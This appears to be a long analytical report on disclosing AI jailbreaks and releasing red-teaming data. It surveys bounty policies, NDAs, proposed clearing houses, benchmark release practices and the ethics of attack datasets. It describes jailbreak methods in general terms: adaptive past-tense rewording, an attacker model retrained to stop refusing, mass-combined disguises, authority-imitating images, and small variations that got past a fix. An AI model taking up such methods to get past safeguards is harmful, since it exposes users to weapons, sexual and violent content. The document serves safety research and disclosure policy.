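White Circle's use of mutual contacts is typical. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to approach people they know at AI companies to get attention for their findings. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release, and has contacts that a student who finds a jailbreak at home does not.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for official ways to report flaws to 264 companies, which they took from lists of AI products compiled by the market research firm Gartner. They searched each company's website, the main platforms for reporting flaws, and the web. They found no way to report a security flaw to 96 of the companies (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned flaws specific to AI in their policies.

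Companies that do mention such flaws often exclude jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found that 90% of them accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by questioning it, and 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions change a model's behavior. Only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks and 45% reports of harmful outputs. These percentages come from at most 48 companies, so a few policy changes could shift them noticeably.

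Adversarial examples were in scope at 80%, and an altered photograph that makes a model give forbidden instructions is both an adversarial example and a jailbreak. Someone reporting such an image might therefore do better to describe how it works than what the model wrote.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 entries in a public database of AI incidents. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, but the policies focused on technical flaws such as data leaks. So the problems that most often reach the public are among those that companies are least likely to accept reports about.

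The largest developers offer somewhat more, but not much for images. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes that pay for findings on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. A jailbreak that produces sexual images doesn't fit the weapons bounties, and at other developers the person who finds it may have only an email address or a feedback button.

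An email address for safety reports doesn't guarantee that anyone will read them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address to report a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Mindgard also received only an automatic reply when it reported its image prompt to OpenAI in May 2026. It believes that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but the block was easy to get around. OpenAI did more after the BBC contacted it, but Mindgard could still get harmful images with further small changes.

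These complaints come from people whose reports went badly, so they don't show how often reports succeed. But in Mindgard's case, BBC coverage that didn't print the prompt achieved more than a private report, which supports the view that companies respond to public pressure.

Reports can also stall after a company accepts them. The bounty programmes require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's forbids them to discuss jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has fixed. Companies decide themselves how serious a finding is, by standards they often don't publish. Gleave says companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and don't promise to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits makes this worse, since a written record of a flaw could help someone prove negligence.

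Anthropic has a more open arrangement. After the US government reportedly cut off access to its model Claude Fable 5 over a cyberattack jailbreak, the company opened a channel for reporting similar jailbreaks. Anyone can use it without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay, and it covers only one model and one kind of harm.

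### Proposals for a shared system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now. Non-disclosure agreements should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. Developers should publish their standards for judging severity and let independent experts hear appeals. They should accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm, and they should share jailbreak data and fixes with each other.

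Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a common severity scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that the scale will focus on a jailbreak's consequences, not just on whether one is possible. This would help developers distinguish a prompt that produces a rude picture from one that produces a usable weapon design. But the published framework covers cyberattacks, so companies would need another scale for sexual deepfakes, where a single image can seriously harm one person.

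Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, for the longer term, an independent clearing house that would receive and grade reports, warn every affected developer, and arrange a publication date. It would also pay researchers from a fund that developers contribute to, and publish figures on how long each company takes to fix its models.

Other researchers have argued for coordinated flaw disclosure, which extends the methods of computer security to problems that aren't conventional security flaws. A "flaw" here is anything that lets a system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, so a biased answer and a jailbreak both count. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) calls for standard reports and agreed rules for people who test models. The paper's slides also propose legal protection for outside testers and programmes to coordinate the disclosure of flaws that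 transfer between developers.

*FLARE-AI* puts part of this into practice with a free online form. Its makers first compared 12 existing reporting systems, which had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports. They also consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. People filling it in say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form won't accept reports involving such material and directs people to the proper authorities instead, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. This matters especially for image generators, whose failures can produce such material.

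The form also asks for details that developers need and often don't get, such as the model version and whether the person used an app or the API, the connection that programmers use. In AI or Not's test, ChatGPT and Recraft, another image generator, refused to make children's identity documents in their apps but made them through their APIs. A developer who checked only the app would have missed the problem.

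### One attack on several companies' models

Mindgard's prompt is a good test of these proposals because it worked on two companies' products. After the ChatGPT findings, Mindgard tried it on Grok, which also produced nude and bloody images, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, but Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. SpaceXAI didn't respond to Axios.

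Mindgard currently has to contact each company separately. A researcher who reports a flaw through a bounty programme may not be free to do that, because the non-disclosure agreements leave it unclear whether participants can tell a second company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would write an explicit exception into the agreements, and their clearing house would warn all the companies at once.

*FLARE-AI* lets a person send one report to several developers and suggests recipients based on the models named in it, so it can miss developers whose models nobody has tested. If Mindgard had named only ChatGPT, the software would have had no basis for suggesting SpaceXAI. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) explains that the demonstration version delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. Developers can also ignore these reports, as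 they can emails.

Even if the clearing house warns every affected company at once, it must still decide when to publish. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, raises the question of how long the waiting period should be when a flaw affects every customer who uses a model through its API. Suppose an attack works on four companies' models, and each company has an independent 80% chance of fixing it within 90 days. The chance that all four are ready is $0.8^4$, or about 41%. Waiting for the slowest company lets that company control the date for everyone, but publishing on day 90 will often expose at least one company's users.

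A clearing house could avoid much of this problem by publishing that a flaw exists, how severe it is and which companies haven't fixed it, while keeping the attack private. Slow companies would still feel some pressure to act. Misusers would learn which models to target, but they would still have to find the attack themselves.

A clearing house would also have to decide what counts as a fix. Small variations on Mindgard's prompt still worked after OpenAI added safeguards, so it should test new variations of each attack as well as the reported prompt. It should also test harmless requests, in case the developer has just taught the model to refuse more.

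### Reports about open-weight models

None of these arrangements works as well for open-weight models. The developer can't repair the copies already in use, so a waiting period has no natural end. People may also have trained the model further and published the result under another name. These versions can inherit the flaw, and their makers may be impossible to reach. *FLARE-AI* leaves flaws that spread this way to future work.

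Some open-weight models run on hosting sites, which can act even when the developer can't. AI Forensics wants Hugging Face to screen users' requests to image tools on its site and scan the resulting images. Hugging Face has also worked with the makers of FLARE-AI, so reports could reasonably go to the site as well as to the model's developer. A filter on the site would protect people from casual misuse of the hosted tools, though anyone could still download a model and run it without one.

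A clearing house could also warn organisations that run their own copies of a model. They need to know which models are affected, how serious the flaw is and what kind of filter helps. Warnings sent to thousands of organisations would be hard to keep confidential, so it would be safer to assume they will become public and to send working attacks only to the few organisations that build and test the filters.

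## What researchers release: surveys and cases

Researchers who report a jailbreak often get no answer, and many others may not try to report one. Surveys of published work have found almost no mention of contact with developers, and they suggest that researchers rarely attach conditions when they release attack prompts. A few projects withhold some material, though not always the most dangerous part.

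### What language-security papers report

Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models to see how many followed the ethical customs of computer security. They searched the ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on language processing, for "security" together with the names of several kinds of attack. These included adversarial attacks, backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) and attempts to reconstruct private data. Sixty of the papers date from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024.

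Lent and colleagues found no discussion of ethics in 41 of the 80 papers. If a paper had no ethics section, they read its introduction, limitations and conclusion, and then searched the full text for words related to "ethic".

None of the 80 papers reported coordinated disclosure. The papers came from keyword searches, so they aren't a random sample, but they cover a good part of the field. A separate citation search found about 200 security papers at the main language-processing conferences, including 70 of the 80. In a random sample of 80, a count of zero would mean the true share was very probably below 4%.

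The zero is less damning than it looks, because many of the researchers attacked either models they had trained themselves or BERT and RoBERTa, two older models from Google and Meta that anyone can download. Nobody needs a warning about a model that was never used outside the researcher's laboratory, but Lent and colleagues think the two companies should still hear about flaws in BERT and RoBERTa, which remain in wide use. The papers on newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, are more worrying because they don't make clear whether the researchers told the company, though some may have done so without mentioning it.

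A paper can easily mention that its researchers disclosed a flaw. Lent and colleagues point to a 2024 paper outside their sample in which Carlini and colleagues showed how to steal part of a commercial language model. Carlini's team reported the flaw to OpenAI, waited for the company to respond and reduce the risk, and described these steps in the paper. Lent and colleagues didn't search for jailbreaks or image attacks, so researchers who publish those may behave differently.

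The papers mentioned misuse more often than any other harm, but only 37% mentioned it. Papers on backdoors were the most likely to mention it and papers on adversarial attacks the least. Some researchers who proposed defences said that nobody could misuse their work, while others warned that criminals might study a defence to get around it. This disagreement affects what researchers release, because those who see no possible misuse have no reason to withhold anything or warn anyone.

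Lent and colleagues also found that 36% of the papers had no usable public code, which they count as a failing. The figure is hard to interpret because it combines papers that never offered code with papers whose links had stopped working or whose online folders contained only a description. A researcher who withheld a dangerous program on purpose counts the same as one whose link expired. The sample also includes papers on defences, and withholding a defence's code seldom protects anyone. A survey that recorded why the code was missing would show more about researchers' judgement.

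All 80 papers had passed peer review. According to Lent and colleagues, major conferences and journals require researchers to follow the Code of Ethics of the ACM, a professional society for computing, but the code is too general to settle every case. Kaffee and colleagues wrote a more specific checklist for language research, with questions about whether anyone could use the work for military purposes, to oppress a group, or to spread disinformation. Lent and colleagues point out that for security research the answer to each question will typically be yes. A reviewer can't use such a checklist to tell which attacks need restricting.

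Reviewers would learn more by asking which developers the researchers told, when they told them, and what they are withholding and why. Lent and colleagues recommend something similar. They want researchers to contact the affected company 60 to 90 days before publication and say so in the paper. For an open-weight model, researchers should at least try to alert the developer or the site that hosts it. They should publish code where appropriate and otherwise explain why not. If they think the code is too dangerous to release, Lent and colleagues want them to ask whether to publish the attack at all. The answer will often be yes, because a general description can warn users without giving anyone a working tool.

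Conference rules can apply to only part of the field. Lent and colleagues note that many papers on attacks appear as preprints, which researchers can post without peer review.

### Thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 sets of prompts, published between 2023 and 2025, that researchers use to test whether models will write malicious software. These releases are closer to attack benchmarks, and they range from 100 to 12,662 prompts. One is JailbreakBench, though only about 10 of its 100 harmful requests concern malware or hacking.

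Anyone could download any of the 13 sets without applying for access. None had a takedown policy, meaning a stated way to ask for a prompt's removal. Five gave no licence in the places Young and Moody checked. Most of the others had licences that allow almost any use, and one allowed only non-commercial use, which is unlikely to deter criminals.

Every set was open partly because of how Young and Moody chose them. They describe their criteria in two slightly different ways, and the stricter version required a set to be public, so a team that kept its prompts private was unlikely to appear in the review. The review therefore shows that researchers who publish such sets rarely restrict them, but it doesn't show how many decide against publishing. Young and Moody also have a stake in the question, since they offer their own malicious-code prompts only to people who apply and recommend that others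 do the same.

The lack of takedown policies is harder to justify, because a public set could easily have one. Comments on six of the sets go through GitHub, a code-sharing site where messages are normally public. Anyone who reports there that a prompt contains working malware also tells everyone else where to find it. Another set is on Hugging Face under an account whose name begins "anonymous-author", which makes it harder to know whom to ask for a removal. Young and Moody recommend a named maintainer and an email address for removal requests.

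Open release also has a scientific benefit, because outsiders need the prompts to fix problems in earlier work. Young and Moody found that none of the 13 projects reported how often independent labellers agreed on whether a model had refused. They propose sending all the prompt sets through the same panel of five judge models to make the results comparable.

### Two attacks built from open benchmarks

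According to Maple and colleagues, JailbreakBench requires people who submit an attack to release the prompts, so that others can reproduce the result and catch exaggerated success rates. The project also includes 300 items with human judgements, which outsiders can use to check the automatic judge.

*A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) uses JailbreakBench's harmful requests to attack image generators. Its system, PAST2HARM, rewords a request and tries again if the generator refuses. Mukhopadhyay reports success rates of 83% on Google's Nano Banana Pro, 67% on GPT-Image-2 and 100% on SD-XL, an open model. These figures may be too high. A comparison elsewhere in the paper gives the full method an average of 62.3%. The judge was GPT-4o, a language model, and White Circle's human reviewers found that automatic judges had greatly overstated the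 success of earlier attacks on image generators.

Mukhopadhyay announces the release of almost everything: the plain requests, the reworded versions, the code and the generated images. The reworded prompts may be quite useful to someone who wants to misuse the generators. Prompts developed on one generator worked on the others 53% to 56% of the time, again according to the automatic judge. If that is right, a fix by one company would leave other companies' users exposed, and the prompts are far more dangerous than the older DREAM prompts, which hardly worked on the commercial generators that White Circle tested.

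The images raise a separate problem because a picture can do harm as soon as somebody shares it, while a written answer usually does harm only when somebody acts on it. Mukhopadhyay's images include invented newspaper articles about American presidents and material glorifying suicide. Someone could download a fake article and post it without using a model. Mukhopadhyay hides some of the nudity in the paper's illustrations, which protects readers but doesn't prevent misuse if the download contains the full pictures.

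Image generators typically have one filter that screens the prompt and another that checks the finished picture. Developers need the prompts in this release to improve the first filter, and they can make the pictures they need for the second privately by running those prompts on their own models. Outsiders who doubt the 83% figure need to see the original images, but gated access would be enough for them.

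*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) withholds its attack prompts and releases most of its other material. It tests models in conversations of up to ten rounds. One model writes the attacks, and three others score each reply from 1 (a firm refusal) to 5 (complete, usable help). In a pilot study with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, four of 15 conversations produced a jailbreak.

The release includes the model that writes the attacks. Ordinary models are poor at this job because of their safeguards; in Owiredu-Ashley's early tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack. Owiredu-Ashley therefore retrained an open-weight model until it rarely refused, using 10,724 examples from JailbreakBench and two other public benchmarks, with additions from GPT-4o mini. Anyone who has this model can produce new attack prompts for their own aims, so withholding the old prompts protects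 very little. White Circle's plan for RISE has the same weakness.

It is less clear how much the attacker model adds to what misusers could already do. Owiredu-Ashley ran it on four powerful data-centre processors, which would deter a casual user. Training it took about ten hours on one such processor and relied mostly on public data, so a skilled group could make its own version. The release probably matters most to people who can rent the hardware but couldn't do the training, and nobody knows how many of them want to misuse it.

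Some of ADVERSA's other restrictions are also oddly chosen. Owiredu-Ashley withholds the descriptions of two of the five harmful aims, but neither led to a jailbreak on any model. The paper names the three that did and describes in general terms the pretexts that worked. Hiding the more serious aims is defensible, since a better attacker might achieve them later, but it doesn't protect against the weaknesses the study found.

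The conversation logs may be a bigger problem. ADVERSA records each reply with its prompt, and in three of the four successful conversations all three judges gave the reply the top score. A reader can get the harmful content without needing the prompt that produced it, unless the published logs leave out those replies.

These projects also show that a takedown could achieve little once a set has spread. Mukhopadhyay notes that 18% of JailbreakBench's requests came from AdvBench, an older set, and those requests then went into PAST2HARM. Owiredu-Ashley's attacker learned from both sets. If the makers of AdvBench removed a request today, it would remain in later benchmarks and might influence any model trained on it. A takedown policy is still worth having, especially for a prompt that names a private person, but it works best in the first days after release.

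The table compares these projects with White Circle's RISE and MLCommons' v1.0 benchmark by what each team has released or says it will release.

| Project | Attack prompts | Images | Code | Model outputs | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Open | None (text only) | Judge and test settings open | 300 items with human judgements | Anyone |
| PAST2HARM, by Mukhopadhyay | Open | Open, with some redacted in the paper | Open | The images | Anyone |
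| ADVERSA, by Owiredu-Ashley | Withheld | None (text only) | Open, with the attacker model | Conversation logs open | Anyone, except for the prompts |
| RISE, by White Circle | Final prompts withheld | Unsafe images withheld | Attack program open | The withheld images | Anyone, for the program |
| v1.0, by Maple and colleagues | Withheld | None (text only) | Withheld | Withheld | Authorised reviewers |

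### What MLCommons publishes and what it keeps

Maple and colleagues have the most detailed disclosure policy of the five. They treat the results of a benchmark, as well as its attacks, as material that could help a misuser. Their division looks like this:

| Part of the benchmark | Public | For authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | An overall grade and resilience gap for each named model, plus totals by hazard and by type of attack across all models | Each model's scores by hazard and by type of attack |
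| Attacks | The classification of attacks and a general description of how the team chose them | The names, settings and code of the attacks, and the prompts they produced |
| Judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | The models, instructions and thresholds inside it |
| Records | The procedures for choosing models and seeds | All prompts and answers, with their human labels and scores |

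The public can therefore learn which models and which types of attack did badly or well overall, but not which type of attack works best on a particular model or which model gives the most help with a particular crime. Anyone can still guess that a generally effective attack will work on a generally weak model, so the policy slows a misuser's search but doesn't prevent it.

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* doesn't identify the systems it tested, but v1.0 names all eight. Maple and colleagues gave the developers 14 days' notice of publication. A developer could decline only if the model's licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. Two weeks is much less than the 60 to 90 days that Lent and colleagues recommend, but the team wasn't publishing a working attack, so the developers had less to fix beforehand.

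The team also sent preliminary results and a draft of the policy to its working group and to outside experts before publication. A small research group could usefully do the same with a few people who don't stand to gain from the paper.

### The worst realistic harm

Maple and colleagues judged each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow from its release, rather than the harm they expected in a typical case. They reasoned that nobody can take back a published result. Even if 9,999 of a table's 10,000 readers used it to choose a safer model, the team would still ask what the remaining reader could do with it.

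Taken strictly, this test could justify withholding almost anything, because it is nearly always possible to imagine a disaster. The word "realistic" therefore matters a great deal. To decide what was realistic for each hazard, the team considered:

- how severe and widespread the harm could be, and whether anyone could reverse it
- whether the content has a lawful use
- whether attackers mainly lack information, as opposed to materials
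- how sophisticated the likely attackers are.

These questions led Maple and colleagues to different plans for two of the gravest hazards. One is weapons that kill indiscriminately, whose worst effects are catastrophic and hard to contain. The need for specialised knowledge is one of the main obstacles to making these weapons, and a model that supplies the knowledge could remove that obstacle. The team therefore expects never to publish results on this hazard in more detail than totals across all the models.

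For most hazards, a misuser could probably find the weakest model without published scores by trying each one, because people can usually tell whether they got what they asked for. But a person with no training in chemistry can't easily tell whether a model's advice on a chemical weapon is real or nonsense. That person might use published scores to find the model whose answers the judge rated most helpful, and so save more than a few hours of testing. The judge isn't a weapons expert either, though, so the advantage may be small.

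The other hazard is child sexual exploitation. The team gave it equal scrutiny because it is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose. Child-safety experts told the team that scores for each model would be valuable to organisations that respond to this kind of abuse, and Maple and colleagues expect to publish these scores in future releases.

The two plans are consistent if judged by who gains from the scores. A child-protection organisation could use them to press the developer of a weak model, or to decide which models to watch. Offenders could also use them to choose a model, a risk the team accepts on the advice of specialists in Europe and North America who reviewed its approach. The specialists' argument was about scores, so it doesn't justify releasing the prompts or answers in this category.

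### Why the finer results have to wait

The team has not yet published each model's scores on individual hazards, including the less dangerous ones, because version 1.0 can't provide margins of error. One of MLCommons' member organisations argued that such sensitive results must be accurate, and the team agreed to publish them only with those margins.

One reason is that each hazard has only 24 seeds. If a model gives unsafe answers to three of the 24 plain requests about a hazard, its rate is 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 31%. A second model that gives six unsafe answers has a rate of 25% and an interval of about 12% to 45%. The second rate is twice as high, but the intervals overlap so much that a reader couldn't safely say which model is worse. Each model also received many disguised requests, but these were all versions of the same 24 seeds, so they add less information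 than the same number of independent requests would.

The judge adds further error. It labels each answer only as safe or unsafe, with no measure of confidence. A margin of error calculated from the number of answers would leave out the judge's frequent mistakes, so the range the team reported would be too narrow.

This is a good reason to wait, because an unreliable score could unfairly damage a developer or lead a child-protection organisation to concentrate on the wrong model. But the same reasoning applies to the totals the team published for each hazard. They appear to two decimal places with no margins of error, although they come from the same judge and the same 24 seeds. Testing eight models gives more answers, but it doesn't make the seeds any more representative. A margin of error beside each total would show readers how imprecise the rates are.

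### What outsiders can't check

Maple and colleagues say that people should verify a benchmark's claims through retained evidence and independent review, rather than trust the developer's word. They keep full records for this purpose and suggest tools such as secure storage and confidential appendices. So far they mention only one review, in which an MLCommons member organisation checked the code for the attacks. A member can review the code carefully, but it is less independent than a laboratory with no connection to the project. The paper also lists a contributor from Google DeepMind, and Google made two of the eight models tested. There is no sign that this affected the results, but an outside reviewer would help to settle concerns about the overlap.

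The team's mistake with Qwen 2.5 7B, which both wrote prompts for one attack and was among the models tested, shows what outsiders are missing. The team noticed the overlap only after running the tests, and it calculated the largest effect this could have had. If $R$ is the model's share of unsafe answers under attack, leaving out one of the 11 attacks could lower it by at most

$$\frac{1 - R}{10}$$

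For a model with 40% unsafe answers, this is at most 6 percentage points. The team says the change wouldn't move Qwen into a different grade. Readers can check this formula but not the actual effect, because the results for each attack are private. They also couldn't have found the mistake themselves, because MLCommons doesn't name its attacks. Maple and colleagues deserve credit for reporting it, but the public has to rely on them to find any future mistakes.

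Outsiders could still attempt a partial replication by choosing seeds from MLCommons' public practice prompts, taking attacks of each type from published research, and scoring the answers with the public rules. If the models came out in a similar order, that would be fairly strong evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the team's private choices. If the order were different, outsiders couldn't tell whether the seeds, the attacks or the judge had caused the difference. With JailbreakBench, they can rerun the original prompts and rule out at least one of these explanations.

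Secrecy also limits which models the team can test. Maple and colleagues used only open-weight models in v1.0, partly to stop hosting companies from recording the prompts and partly because those companies' terms of service might forbid the test. The benchmark therefore leaves out the commercial assistants that many people use. The team plans to include hosted models later, but each test could expose the private prompts to another company.

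This policy would be harder to apply to images. The team hasn't yet had to apply it in full to them, because version 1.0, unlike the v0.5 draft, covers only text. Its reasons for withholding attack prompts would apply equally to an image with a harmful request written on it. The case for secrecy is weaker for optimised images because they seldom transfer to other models, though anyone can copy one and use it on the model it was made for.

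The team could make up for much of what is lost by keeping the attack prompts private if it let a laboratory outside MLCommons rerun a random sample of them, check the judge's verdicts on the answers, and publish the error rates.

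## Publicly available and synthetic attack data

Researchers who release attack data often reassure readers that it was already public or that it is synthetic, meaning that a model or program generated it. These points matter because attackers could in principle have found public material themselves, and nobody had to pose for a generated picture. But public or synthetic attacks may still work, and the data may be a poor test.

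Researchers can get attack data in four main ways. They can collect it from people or the web, rebuild it from earlier datasets, have a model generate it, or run an attack program against a model and keep the attacks that succeed. Multimodal benchmarks often combine several of these.

Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, built AdvBench-M by sorting the 500 harmful requests in AdvBench into eight categories and using Google to find 30 images for each category, 240 in all. MM-SafetyBench has 5,040 text-image pairs. According to the 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues, its images were generated from keywords with Stable Diffusion. VLJailbreakBench was generated with models throughout. Google's Gemini wrote the requests, 916 of which were kept, and other models turned these into attacks. The benchmark contains 3,654 image-text samples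 that succeeded against a target model.

### Photographs from the web

The fact that a photograph is already public is a fairly weak reason to include it in a dataset. A photographer who posts a picture online has let people look at it, but hasn't thereby given them permission to copy it into a dataset. The people in the picture may not have agreed even to the original posting.

AdvBench-M's categories include physical assault, terrorism, and self-harm and suicide, and pictures of these subjects can easily show victims, patients or bystanders. A man photographed running from an explosion may not mind the picture appearing on a news site, but he would probably object if a benchmark paired it with a request for help building a bomb.

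NatureMMJail, a newer dataset, raises the same problem. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the survey's, introduced it in *Dressed in Authority*. They took photographs from Google Images and had GPT-4.1 write ten harmful requests about each, so the 2,500 pairs use about 250 photographs. One of the five categories is identity discrimination. If a photograph in that category shows real members of a minority, the request paired with it may insult them. The paper has no statement about consent or copyright.

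Liu and colleagues prefer photographs because they want to test what a malicious user might really upload. That is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't require strangers' pictures. A set of 250 images is small enough for a team to license, or to photograph with people who have agreed. Many of the images don't have to show a person, such as the paper's example of a label on a controlled medicine.

A team could also publish links instead of files. The owner of a photograph could then withdraw it from the benchmark by taking it down, but later testers would not have the same set.

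### Half a million public prompts in one place

Text prompts seldom identify anyone, so the main question about releasing them is whether gathering public attacks makes misuse easier. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) merged 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14 sources into JailbreakDB. They describe it as the largest public jailbreak dataset, and anyone can download it. Labels identify each prompt's source and separate plain harmful requests from disguised ones.

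Gathering the prompts in one place saves time for everyone. If it takes an hour to find, download and convert each of the 48 sources, someone who wants to misuse the prompts now avoids 48 hours of work. A determined group could have put in those hours, but a casual user probably wouldn't have bothered. A small company that can't afford its own red team also saves the time, and it can use the harmless prompts to check that a new filter doesn't block ordinary users.

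JailbreakDB is a large collection, but it doesn't record which prompts succeeded on which models, so it probably gives a misuser only modest extra help. If 1% of the disguised prompts still work against some model, someone who picks them at random will need about 100 tries to get one success, and the company may well notice an account with 99 refusals. The true rate could be higher or lower, but White Circle's trial of the old DREAM prompts suggests that it may be very low.

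The same team's second dataset, PromptSecurity-Eval, does record this. Hong and colleagues ran 20 attacks on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, with and without added defences. They released 166,200 records containing the models' answers, the judges' verdicts and the settings. On the six hosted models with no added defence, the 16 black-box attacks drew harmful answers 26.5% of the time on average, and the best one did so 56.3% of the time. Someone who knows which attack is best can therefore expect about twice as many successes as someone who picks one at random.

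Anyone could identify the best attack from the averages alone, but the records also contain the models' answers. The main judge rated about 6,300 of the answers to attacks on undefended models as harmful, and anyone can read them. Hong and colleagues have left human checking of the judge to future work, so outsiders need the answers to do that checking, but gated access would be enough.

The team could sensibly use JailbreakDB's label for disguised prompts to divide the release, leaving the plain and harmless prompts open to everyone and giving the disguised ones only to approved testers. Hong and colleagues advise people who test a new attack to start from the plain requests, whereas people who test a defence need the disguised prompts.

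Merging datasets can also make it harder to tell where a prompt came from. Hong and colleagues traced one group of harmless prompts to an earlier collection whose description doesn't identify the original page. Other rows come from an old version of an attack program that its makers later corrected. Someone who wants to ask for permission, request a removal or report an error may have to work back through several collections, and may still not find the original author.

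### What generated data avoids

Generated images have an advantage for subjects such as violence and self-harm, because nobody has to be hurt or photographed to make them. Sexual images of children are an exception, since generating them can itself be a serious crime.

An attack can work whether a person or a model wrote it. The harder part of VLJailbreakBench was developed against GPT-4o mini, but its attacks also succeeded 46.3% of the time on GPT-4o and 19.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as scored by an automatic judge. Those models are now old, but a set made the same way against a current model could be just as useful to someone seeking to misuse one.

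An optimised image that doesn't show a real person can also be dangerous. Niu and colleagues optimised an image against three versions of a small open model and report that it worked on four other open models between 28% and 59% of the time. Schaeffer's team later found almost no such transfer, but an image that works only on the models it was optimised against can still be dangerous.

Generated images can also resemble real people, either because a user requested a famous person or because a generated face happens to look like a private individual. Attack images can imitate real organisations too. Liu and colleagues made some that look like pages from real journals, a newspaper and a police department, and a reader who came across one outside the study might believe it.

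Removing identifying details can weaken the test. When Liu and colleagues removed the logos, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 74.0% to 53.7% for pages that imitated a science journal, and from 41.6% to 26.6% for pages that imitated a newspaper. The weaker images still worked often enough to show the flaw, so a team could publish examples without logos and keep the stronger versions for approved testers.

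### From 125 requests to 114,000 prompts

Generation also changes how much attack data a small team can produce. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) took 125 harmful requests from one public collection and 912 ways of disguising a request from another. They applied every disguise to every request:

$$125 \times 912 = 114{,}000$$

A person writing ten prompts an hour would need 11,400 hours to produce 114,000 prompts. The program generates another 912 prompts from each new request with little extra effort.

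The large number makes the dataset look like stronger evidence than it is, because prompts built from the same request are likely to get similar results. If $n$ is the number of prompts, $k$ the number built from each request, and $\rho$ the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same request, the set gives about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

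independent prompts. With an invented correlation of 0.1, the 114,000 prompts are worth only about 1,240. The real number would be lower still, because the prompts also share the same 912 disguises.

The size of the release is also a poor measure of its danger, because both ingredients were already public and anyone able to combine them could have made the same list. The more important additions are a ranking of the disguises for each of 14 kinds of cyberattack and a set of models that Hossain and colleagues trained on the better prompts. These models turn a plain request into a new disguised one, so a user isn't limited to the original 125 requests. Hossain and colleagues say they are releasing all their datasets, which a skilled reader could use to train a similar model.

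The ranking may be less useful to misusers than it sounds. Its score measures how well a prompt preserves the original request's meaning and how harmful the prompt itself looks, but a model can still refuse a prompt that scores well on both. This also limits the ranking's usefulness to defenders deciding what to fix first.

### When generated items are poor tests

A computer-generated image meant to show a crime may not look like one. Liu and colleagues give the example of an image meant to represent hacking into a database, which ChatGPT and Gemini may interpret as somebody archiving documents. If a model responds harmlessly to such an image, it hasn't necessarily resisted an attack.

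To measure this problem, Liu and colleagues remade MM-SafetyBench's images with a stronger image generator and used GPT-4.1 to check whether each one expressed the intended harmful meaning. By this check, 70.2% of the new images were still ambiguous.

The criticism is plausible, but the exact figure is doubtful. It describes the remade images, and the originals may have been better or worse. Human experts checked whether attacks had succeeded in a sample of the study's results, but they did not check whether images were ambiguous. The benchmark's strongest version also adds the harmful words to the image, which may make an ambiguous picture clear enough.

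A model's verdict can also depend heavily on what it receives along with the item. Hong and colleagues had the same judge score one attack's outputs twice. When given the attack prompt with each output, the judge marked 83% to 94% of them harmful, depending on which model had helped write the attack, but it marked only 3% to 18% harmful when given the original request instead. A small change to GPT-4.1's instructions might likewise have changed the 70.2% figure considerably.

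Liu and colleagues also benefit from a high figure, because they offer NatureMMJail as the replacement. They report no matching figure for their own photographs, and GPT-4.1 would probably have found those pairs clear anyway, since it wrote the requests. A fairer check would mix 200 images from each dataset and ask several people what each image shows, without telling them its source. With 200 images from each, a rate near 70% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

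Another of their results is more damaging to MM-SafetyBench and doesn't depend on ambiguous pictures. On a reduced version of the benchmark, the judge rated GPT-4.1's answers to every plain text request as harmful in five of the 13 categories, including legal, financial and health advice. An attack can't raise a rate that is already 100%, so these categories can't measure resistance to jailbreaks. MLCommons left specialised advice out of its benchmark for a related reason. Researchers who average all 13 categories will report a high success rate for almost any attack, even if the attack has no effect.

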